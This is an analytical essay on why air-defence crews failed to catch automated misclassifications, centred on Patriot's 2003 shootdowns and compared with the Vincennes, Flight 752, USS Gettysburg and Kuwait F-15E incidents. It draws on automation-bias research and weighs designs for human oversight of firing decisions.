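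The report warned about crews but did not mention software labelling aircraft as missiles. A trainer who read it in 1994 would have learned that operators might fail to catch an error, but would have had to look in the operational test results to find out which error to prepare them for.

Hawley had planned to study the problem with a low-cost simulator that let operators choose how much to leave to the computer. For example, they could identify some tracks themselves and let the computer handle the engagements. The contract ended for lack of money before the full simulator was ready or the experiments could begin.

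The report was not widely distributed either. According to a notice at the front, the Army's research institute sent it to the Defense Technical Information Center, a Pentagon document library, and gave it no other primary distribution. Trainers and doctrine writers could have obtained a copy, but only if they knew it existed.

### What changed after 2003

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. It added more oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. When he wrote in 2017, instructors were encouraging trainees to query the system about its classification and identification of a track, and showing them how. Crews were therefore learning about the error by then, although he does not say when the lessons began.

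The Army also gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must consent to each engagement. Unlike the standby arrangement of 2003, it lets a crew prepare the launchers without starting an engagement.

Changing the training itself was harder. With the air-defence school, Hawley's team set up a demonstration in which soldiers from an operational Patriot unit practised air battles under expert instructors. The team judged the results positive, and the Army began to let units acquire the extra training equipment. But it did little to adopt the closely supervised practice, which the team considered the most important part. The Army had responded to test findings in the same way, supplying equipment more readily than it changed how people worked.

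By 2017 the Army had still not lengthened training substantially, and most of its changes were additions to older courses. Soldiers also moved on before they became fully proficient at managing an air battle. Armed Forces Journal attributes part of this turnover to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but a considerable part to the Army's normal system for assigning jobs.

Adding the 2003 incidents to a course also has limits. Hawley and colleagues had warned that trainees may come to treat a known surprise as routine. After a scenario has been used about three times, trainees recognise it and start playing to win. A crew could learn to question the label on a silent jet near an airfield and still believe a false track caused by radar interference. Better training would vary the errors so that crews learn to look for evidence against a label, not just remember two famous accidents.

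DOT&E's reports support Hawley's complaint that training had not caught up. After the PDB-6.5 test, DOT&E reported in 2010 that Patriot's complexity had exceeded operators' capabilities and training, and recommended better training. Its director, Michael Gilmore, said the level of expertise required "exceeds the current Army training standard". The Army Evaluation Center had reached almost the same conclusion about PDB-6, in very similar words. DOT&E may have drawn on that work, so the two findings may not be fully independent. Even so, the problem had persisted through a new software build and another operational test.

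In 2014 DOT&E wrote that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". There was no money to improve the training, and management had decided to accept the risk to the operational test assessment. DOT&E reported no decision about the risk to friendly aircraft. It also asked the Army to use test units with a realistic mix of skill, because an unusually good crew could make the training look better than it was.

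The same report shows that equipment faults could also go unfixed for a long time. Patriot's radar was not reliable enough, there was no money to fix it before the next operational test, and management accepted that risk too. But the project office planned to replace the radar, and a new one has since reached testing. DOT&E mentioned no comparable plan for training.

These reports cover training for complex engagements in general and do not mention whether crews knew about misclassification. They support Hawley's view that training was inadequate but do not confirm his account of what crews had lacked before 2003. DOT&E later found, in its assessment of PDB-8.1, that training had improved.

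### Heavy demand and new battalions

Recent evidence on crews is mostly about their workload. In July 2025 General James Mingus, the Army's vice chief of staff, called Patriot "our most stressed force element". The Army had 15 Patriot battalions, not counting two used for training. One was unavailable because of a major overhaul, and another had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*).

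Long deployments give crews more time at their consoles, some of it in combat. The battalion in the Middle East helped defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles that June. But long, uneventful watches give crews little practice in deciding whether a label is wrong, and constantly deployed units may have less time for demanding exercises.

The Army plans to add four battalions, which should eventually spread the work. In the short term, it may have to staff them with experienced people from existing battalions or with newly trained crews, and either could lower average experience. The remarks Trevithick reports include no figures on how long soldiers stay in crew jobs, so they do not show whether the turnover Hawley described has improved.

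Mingus expects the new radar and command network to make the existing 15 battalions as useful as about 30 would be today. Crews will have to learn both systems while the demand for deployments continues.

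## Can operators be relied on to catch the error?

The Army relied on operators to make up for Patriot's unreliable classification, but according to Hawley, testers never checked whether they could. In their 2006 report on training, Hawley and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in automated systems. Designers automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than people, but then leave people in place to overrule the machine when it is wrong. This works only if those people can tell when the machine is wrong.

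### What a correction requires

An operator needs five things to keep a wrong label from leading to a launch: a reason to doubt the label, information the classifier has not already used, some knowledge of how the classifier goes wrong, enough time, and the authority to hold fire. If each were present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be present only 59% of the time.

The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked most of them:

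| Condition | The Tornado crew's situation |
|---|---|
| A reason to doubt the label | The screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and their training had taught them to trust the system |
| Independent information | They had no data link, and the missing IFF reply had already counted towards the label |
| Knowledge of the fault | The Army had not put the test findings on misclassification into operator training |
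| Time | Less than ten seconds according to Hawley, or about a minute according to the RAF board |
| Authority to hold fire | Probably, since the crew themselves decided to fire |

An operator with ten seconds to decide can look up one more fact on the screen, but doesn't have time to send battalion a question through a neighbouring battery and wait for the answer. The target's speed might have been a clue, since most anti-radiation missiles fly faster than a descending jet. But the operator would have had to know that the software's limits for classifying a target as a missile also covered slow targets.

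Extra time alone might not have saved the Tornado. Even with the minute the board estimated, a crew with no reason to doubt the label had no reason to radio for more information.

### Long, quiet watches

People are poor at watching for rare events. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites 1982 research showing that even highly motivated operators find it difficult to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little is happening. The report doesn't describe the experiments or say how far performance falls.

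After hours of quiet, a Patriot crew may lose track of which friendly aircraft are out and when they are due back, which leaves them nothing to check a missile label against. This is a greater danger than overlooking the symbol for an incoming missile, which they are unlikely to do. Operators who only monitor a machine are also slow to step in, as Hawley warned in 1994. If the crew has only ten seconds, a delay of three or four seconds uses up much of the time for checking.

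### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple form of aircraft identification. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds for each. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

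People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to take advice more than automation bias. The participants also averaged only 53% correct in practice, when guessing would have given 50%, so it was quite sensible for them to follow an aid that had supposedly had "extensive testing and training".

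In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

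When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians) do not overlap. These rates probably understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

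Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians. The adjustment allows for this only roughly. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

The experiment resembled air defence in its subject and time limits, but participants had much of what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. They decided for themselves before seeing the advice and had a picture to check it against, whereas a Patriot operator sees the software's label from the start and has no picture of the aircraft. Participants also had to tell friend from enemy, not aircraft from missile, and no lives were at stake.

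Another difference is that the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a Patriot operator may work for years without seeing an aircraft labelled as a missile. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. That finding supports the assumption in the earlier example that crews would miss a larger share of an upgraded classifier's errors.

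The experiment also did not test whether people step in without being prompted, as an operator must in automatic mode. The cadets' 8% is therefore better read as what people can achieve under good conditions than as a forecast for a Patriot crew.

Experience may not solve the problem. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study of mammogram readings in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. But it also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission, meaning failures to act because the automation gave no alert.

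### Does it help to warn people about specific faults?

Limited evidence suggests that warning operators about errors helps. Hawley and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, which found that people can manage with imperfect automation if they know beforehand what kind of errors it makes and why. It also found that an aid less than 75% reliable was worse than no aid.

That threshold is hard to apply to Patriot. Its software labelled nearly all tracks correctly in 2003, so its overall reliability was far above 75%. But telling a crew that the system was 99.9% reliable would not have helped them judge whether a rare label, such as the one on the Tornado, was correct.

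Researchers want operators to have "situation-specific trust", which means relying on the machine in general but doubting it in circumstances where it is known to fail. Hawley and colleagues recommend training for this, but are unsure whether even well-prepared operators could make such judgements in practice, and call for experiments to find out.

In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the "thoroughly tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random for both. The result shows that cadets respond to a general statement about reliability, but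 not that a warning about a particular fault would help them catch it.

Better information about the target may help operators catch errors more than a warning about the machine would. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, additional contextual information about each case, or both. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not on average. The comparison with air defence is loose because radiologists don't work under the threat of missile attack. Still, it suggests that a list of returning flights might help a Patriot crew more than another computer prediction.

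### The case for automatic fire

A crew that stops to check every label will sometimes let a real missile through. Hawley warns that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who have to take part in each engagement. Suppose ten missiles arrive together and the battery has 90 seconds to stop them. If tracking and the interceptors' flight take 60 seconds, the operator has 30 seconds to approve launches. At five seconds each, the operator can approve only six, and the other four missiles get through even if the operator makes no mistakes.

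Human checking also puts lives at risk in a smaller attack. In the earlier example based on the 2003 war, a hypothetical error rate of one in 10,000 sorties produced 4.1 false missile labels alongside nine real missiles. Suppose each false label would kill two airmen if nobody caught it, each missile let through would kill ten people, and crews catch half of the false labels. Checking then saves about four airmen, while the nine missiles threaten 90 people. Checking saves lives on balance only if it causes the battery to miss fewer than 4.6% of the missiles it would otherwise have stopped.

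In the massed attack from the same example, with 500 missiles and an average of 0.5 false labels, the limit is one missile in 10,000. No human check is likely to stay within that limit, so automatic fire is the better choice. For targets labelled as anti-radiation missiles, holding fire can be better. If the enemy has few or no such missiles, most of those labels are false, and holding fire adds little risk.

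People are also slow to trust automation again after it has failed, according to research cited by Hawley and colleagues. When the failures followed a pattern, people distrusted the system until they understood the pattern and learned to work around it. Echo Battery's officers were probably right to ignore fifteen missile tracks the day after the F/A-18 was lost, but they would have ignored a real missile among them too. Telling crews exactly which labels are unreliable could therefore also help them keep trusting the others.

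The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The West Point study reports even more distrust, counting about 45% of rounds in both groups as rejections of correct AI advice, but that count is probably too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so the count would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. Most of them had probably already chosen the right answer and kept it.

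### Which kind of oversight would have helped?

American air-defence systems must operate under "positive human control". Hawley says nobody has clearly defined this, and officials consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice. How oversight is designed therefore matters more than whether a person is present.

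| Remedy | Would it have saved the Tornado? | Would it have saved the F/A-18? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode for ballistic missiles only | No, because a crew decided to fire | No, because the label said ballistic missile | Some laboratory support for changing modes as conditions change |
| A second look at battalion level | Probably, if the battery could get an answer in time | Only with information from outside Patriot | An inconclusive trial in the PDB-6 test |
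| A display that shows why the software chose a label | Perhaps | Probably not, if the track was false | Mixed findings from other fields |
| Tests that score crew and machine together | Only by leading to other changes | Only by leading to other changes | Not a safeguard in itself, but a way to compare the others |

Under a rule the Army already had in 1997, a target's label determines whether the system engages it automatically or needs human approval. The weakness of this rule is that an aircraft mislabelled as a ballistic missile can be engaged without the human approval that might have caught the error.

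Crews could instead choose the mode to suit the situation, for example using automatic fire only during a massed attack. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people performed better when the division of work with the machine could change than when it was fixed. But the number of missile tracks on the screen would be a poor basis for switching to automatic fire, as Echo Battery's fifteen doubtful tracks show. Crews would need a source other than Patriot to confirm the attack.

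A separate decision to fire would correct the flaw in the 2003 standby-launcher arrangement, but it would not catch the error if the battalion was looking at the same false track as the battery.

A battery crew might also defer to the battalion too readily. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst said to have had extensive testing and training. They did so about 24% of the time, regardless of how well they had done during practice. If battalion only repeats what the battery's own radar has reported, the crew may mistake it for independent confirmation. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated their own information and the AI's predictions as statistically independent.

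Checking Patriot's classification therefore requires information from outside the system, and operators can more easily take the time to get it when they suspect an aircraft than when they suspect a ballistic missile.

A display that gave the reasons for a label could have shown the crew that fired on the Tornado that the missing IFF reply had already counted towards the missile label. It could also have shown how close the target was to the edge of the missile criteria. But if the crew that fired on the F/A-18 was looking at a false track, seeing the reasons would have made the track more convincing, because it had a plausible launch point and a predicted impact point at the crew's own position.

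Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of research on AI advice, which found that the most effective designs get users to think critically and check the answer for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In the early 1990s, the Air Force had a system that compared a pilot's simulated interceptions with the tactics manual and could show the rules behind each criticism. Such explanations are useful for training, but a pilot reviewing an exercise has far more than ten seconds to read them.

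Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining better design with changes to training and procedures. For Patriot, this would involve teaching crews what the reasons on the display mean and which ones should make them hold fire.

Tests that score crew and machine together would check the assumption that the Army left untested. Measuring how often crews catch the error takes far fewer trials than measuring how often the software makes it, because testers can plant false labels in a simulator. If crews caught 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate would run from about 66% to 90%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show that about a fifth of false labels might get past them.

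The testers would have to mix the false labels with real missile attacks and score both kinds of mistake, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by never firing. The testers would also have to keep the false labels rare and unannounced, because a crew that expects a trick will check more carefully than one on an ordinary watch. The Army could then repeat the test with a new display or a battalion check to find out how many more aircraft each one saves and how many more missiles it lets through.

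## Have other air-defence shootdowns followed the same pattern?

The US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988 even though the ship's computer was right, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a computer that was wrong. On 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

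The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's automated system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles and records what it measures. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found from its recordings that the airliner had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. Yet members of the crew had reported that it was descending, and one had read a military code. The investigators thought an operator had probably left the IFF query aimed at the airfield and picked up a reply from a military aircraft there. They concluded that Aegis had worked as designed.

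A more accurate classifier would therefore not have saved the airliner, but a clearer display might have. Aegis showed a track's altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings, in this case during a gunfight, to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing this on the display. The Navy also started a research programme on how teams make decisions under stress. Both remedies suit a crew who misread correct data, but in 2003 a Patriot crew could have read their screens correctly and still seen an aircraft labelled as a missile.

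### Flight 752 and a launcher out of alignment

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence crew of Iran's Revolutionary Guards near Tehran mistook an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot's software had. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and it expected retaliation. The crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 short-range launcher at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran's main international airport. All 176 people on board died. Three days later Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

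Iran's civil accident investigators wrote in their final report of March 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by about 105 degrees. An airliner flying west-north-west, away from the airport, would then have appeared to be flying roughly north-north-east, towards the capital, even if the radar measured its distance and speed correctly. The operator also fired without the required authorisation.

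Misalignment explains the error in direction, but not why the operator mistook a climbing airliner for a cruise missile. Other airliners had left the same airport that morning without being fired on. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence that anyone planned the shootdown, but it criticised Iran for not properly explaining what happened. Neither inquiry blamed automatic classification or established whether Iran already knew that its crews made alignment errors.

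### Two jets coming in to land

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The pilot of the second jet accelerated hard, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Marine Corps Times.

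The Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the carrier's group of ships. Hours earlier the group had made its first strikes on the Houthis, the rebel movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. On the cruiser, the first Super Hornet was mistaken for another of those missiles, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a detailed account of the Navy's investigation.

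The decision to fire took about a minute, the same as the RAF board's estimate for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, a study of the investigation, Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026) writes that the Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 GMT and announced at 23:24 that it was engaging one of them in self-defence. The ship fired a second missile about 40 seconds after the first. Marine Corps Times puts the launches about a minute later than Shukla does.

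The first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots, or about 155 metres per second, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. It was a poor match for an anti-ship cruise missile, since most fly considerably faster and end their flight just above the water. Most accounts say the jet had been refuelling other aircraft, but Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) says both jets were returning from airstrikes. A refuelling aircraft flies a slow and predictable path, and TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the shootdown "all the more puzzling" because the Gettysburg had one of the most modern versions of Aegis in service.

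Marine Corps Times reports that the ship had wrongly tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". This suggests that identification failed first and people then decided the unknown tracks were missiles. The Navy blacked out many of its conclusions, but in the published findings it held the captain responsible for the decision to fire and did not blame automatic classification. In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, Patriot's software labelled the aircraft a missile.

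The crew also believed, with some reason, that every friendly jet had already landed. The carrier group had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence that evening, which surprised the cruiser's captain so much that he called his superiors about it. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. Shukla adds that the Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones they would share with ships' missiles.

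### Eleven IFF faults a day

The Gettysburg had sailed with known problems in its IFF, its Link 16 data link and its Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar data. Its logbook recorded nearly 80 Mode 5 IFF faults in the week before the shootdown, an average of 11 a day. It recorded five more in the last five hours, about twice the average rate.

Shukla writes that nobody reported those five to the ship's superiors, although the carrier group's standing orders required fully working IFF. The Navy publication he quotes defines an equipment "casualty" as a fault that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A fault that goes away after a reset would not meet that definition, however often it comes back. This may help explain why nobody saw a failure every few hours as a reason to stop relying on IFF.

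Sometimes the display showed old IFF data or left out Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the system failed to match replies to the tracks on the shared network. Link 16, which aircraft use to broadcast their own positions, should have been a second way to recognise the jets, but it was down for about three hours that evening. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND research institute, told Task & Purpose that the ship's equipment for handling those position reports was also deficient.

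The faulty IFF equipment was on the ship this time, whereas in the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado it was in the aircraft. The RAF's remedy of having every aircraft answer an IFF query after take-off would not have helped, because the jets could have passed that test and still appeared as unknown on the Gettysburg. The jets' crews could neither detect the fault nor fix it.

A last automatic safeguard may have failed for the same reason. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the case, states that the cruiser sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot and that its weapon system will not fire at a target that gives a valid reply. If that is right, the safeguard was no more reliable than the IFF equipment it relied on. The commentary isn't an official source, and the Navy's published findings don't settle the point.

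Some of the Gettysburg's sailors knew about the symptoms. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift took over in the Combat Information Center, the room from which the crew fight the ship, while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning. Shukla says the carrier group's staff were also unaware of the problem, whereas Marine Corps Times says the group had left it essentially unaddressed for weeks. Both accounts point to a fault in internal reporting, but if Marine Corps Times is right, people with the authority to act were also at fault.

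It is less clear whether the Navy knew the cause. A Navy officer who briefed reporters on the investigation said that the IFF problem involved how systems worked together and was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". He said the repairs addressed "technical debt", meaning software shortcomings that developers leave for later. But he also said that the Navy had "discovered" how widespread the problem was, and TWZ does not say when. The crew's log is therefore good evidence that the fault was known on one ship, but not that the Navy had knowingly left it in the whole fleet.

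### Who could have stopped the second missile?

The investigation found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They lacked what the Navy calls "forceful backup", speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on tracks that the group had taken for a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer on the group's staff, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

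Under the group's system of "command by negation", subordinates act on their own judgement unless a superior overrules them. This resembles the "management by exception" in the 1997 Patriot manual and has the same weakness. Shukla argues that the system suits a force whose equipment all works, and that the group needed tighter control because of its known faults. The arrangement was even weaker because the ship with the faulty picture was also in charge of air defence for the whole group.

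The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. That was a lot to expect in the roughly 40 seconds between the missiles, when the admiral still had to work out that the first shot was a mistake. It would have been easier to act earlier in the evening, for example by ordering the Gettysburg not to fire without confirmation while its IFF was unreliable. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

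The ships also had little practice working together. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it three days earlier. A crew who had worked with the carrier's jets every night might have recognised the two descending tracks as jets coming in to land.

### What the Navy said and what it fixed

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gave three contributing causes for the Gettysburg shootdown: too little training together, a lack of forceful backup, and a lack of cohesion in the group. This short public summary does not mention IFF or the data link, both of which the investigation found faulty, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that the Navy had a training problem. Central Command's 2004 announcement on the Tornado also named only some of the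 causes, but it blamed equipment, the aircraft's transponder.

The Navy also repaired equipment. Officials told reporters in December 2025 that it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to fix deficiencies in Aegis, and had started 15 training initiatives. The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025, and the investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units. Shukla says the immediate response also included a sharp cut in flying and stricter firing procedures.

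This response was broader than the air-defence branch's response to the PDB-6 test, after which only equipment faults required a plan. But the officials said the software repairs were still under way, and they gave no test results showing that the IFF fault had been fixed. Investigators also found that details of the incident had reached social media because the jets' crews were upset that nobody was acting to prevent another one.

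### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, on the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released that day, said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

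A country's air defences include its fighters as well as ground-based systems such as Patriot, which Kuwait operates, but many people assumed that a ground-based system had shot down the three US F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who said the next day that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing three sources familiar with the first accounts, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet had launched three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ relayed the report but could not confirm it.

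The physical evidence favours the Hornet. Video appears to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. Both TWZ and a former fighter pilot interviewed by Air & Space Forces Magazine thought this looked like damage from small missiles fired from behind. A Patriot interceptor hits much harder and would have been less likely to leave all six people alive. If a pilot did fire, they may have been able to identify the F-15Es by eye, since it was daylight and short-range missiles are fired from fairly close. The mistake would then have little to do with how a ground radar classifies tracks.

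Some writers have nevertheless treated the incident as a lesson about automation. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) links it to a dispute between Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article gives no evidence that AI played any part and acknowledges that the cause may never become known. It mentions the report about the Hornet, but says the "general consensus" points to a Patriot, without naming anyone who holds that view.

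Laird is more definite in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, writing that Kuwaiti operators watching a cluttered radar picture identified the F-15Es as Iranian threats and engaged them. His account could fit the Hornet reports if controllers on the ground misread the picture and sent the pilot after the wrong aircraft, but no official has said this happened. Nor has anyone established whether the F-15Es' transponders were on.

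Later official sources add little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire but gives no cause. Kuwait's military said only that it had taken "joint technical measures" afterwards.

A further incident on 4 December 2026 is even less clear. Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, that an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected safely, and the investigation is continuing. The Pentagon has said it will now use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". The phrase does not identify the cause, because it could cover a wrong software label, a missed IFF reply or a pilot's mistake.

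### Which cases resemble Patriot?

| Case | What was mistaken for what | Who or what made the error | Was the weakness known? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An airliner for an F-14 fighter | The crew, whose computer had the correct data | The inquiry found no classification fault | Recommendation for clearer altitude displays; research on decisions under stress |
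| Flight 752, 2020 | An airliner for a cruise missile | The crew, using a launcher they had not aligned | Not established | An Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces in 2023; technical changes unclear |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles | The crew, after IFF and data-link faults | Yes, the crew had logged IFF faults every day | Captain relieved; over $55 million for Aegis repairs; 15 training initiatives |
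| Kuwait, 2026 | Three fighters for an unspecified threat | Not established; unnamed sources suspect a Kuwaiti pilot | Not established | "Joint technical measures", with no details |

None of the four cases is proven to involve a known, unrepaired classification error. The Gettysburg comes closest. Its crew had been recording a fault for at least a week, but it was still there on the night of the shootdown, and the people who needed the warning did not have it. But the fault was in identification and left two friendly jets without a friendly label. The crew made the further mistake of treating them as missiles.

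The IFF fault was probably not enough on its own to cause the shootdown. The Navy says the fault was not confined to the Gettysburg. More than 30 Navy warships took part in the fighting in the region, but the Navy has not reported any other ship shooting down a friendly jet there. The Gettysburg's lack of practice with the group and its crew's belief that every aircraft had landed may explain the difference. A crew with the same fault but a better idea of who was flying could have doubted the missing reply.

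The crew that shot down Flight 752, like the crew that shot down the Tornado, mistook an aircraft for a missile and believed they had little time to act. The case doesn't support the rest of the pattern, because the known cause was a mistake in setting up one launcher, and there is no public record of earlier tests that had revealed it. The Vincennes case was a different kind of failure, in which the ship's system had the correct information but the crew did not take it in. The Kuwait case can't count for or against the pattern until an investigation establishes who fired and why. If the reports about the Hornet are right, the cause was pilot error.
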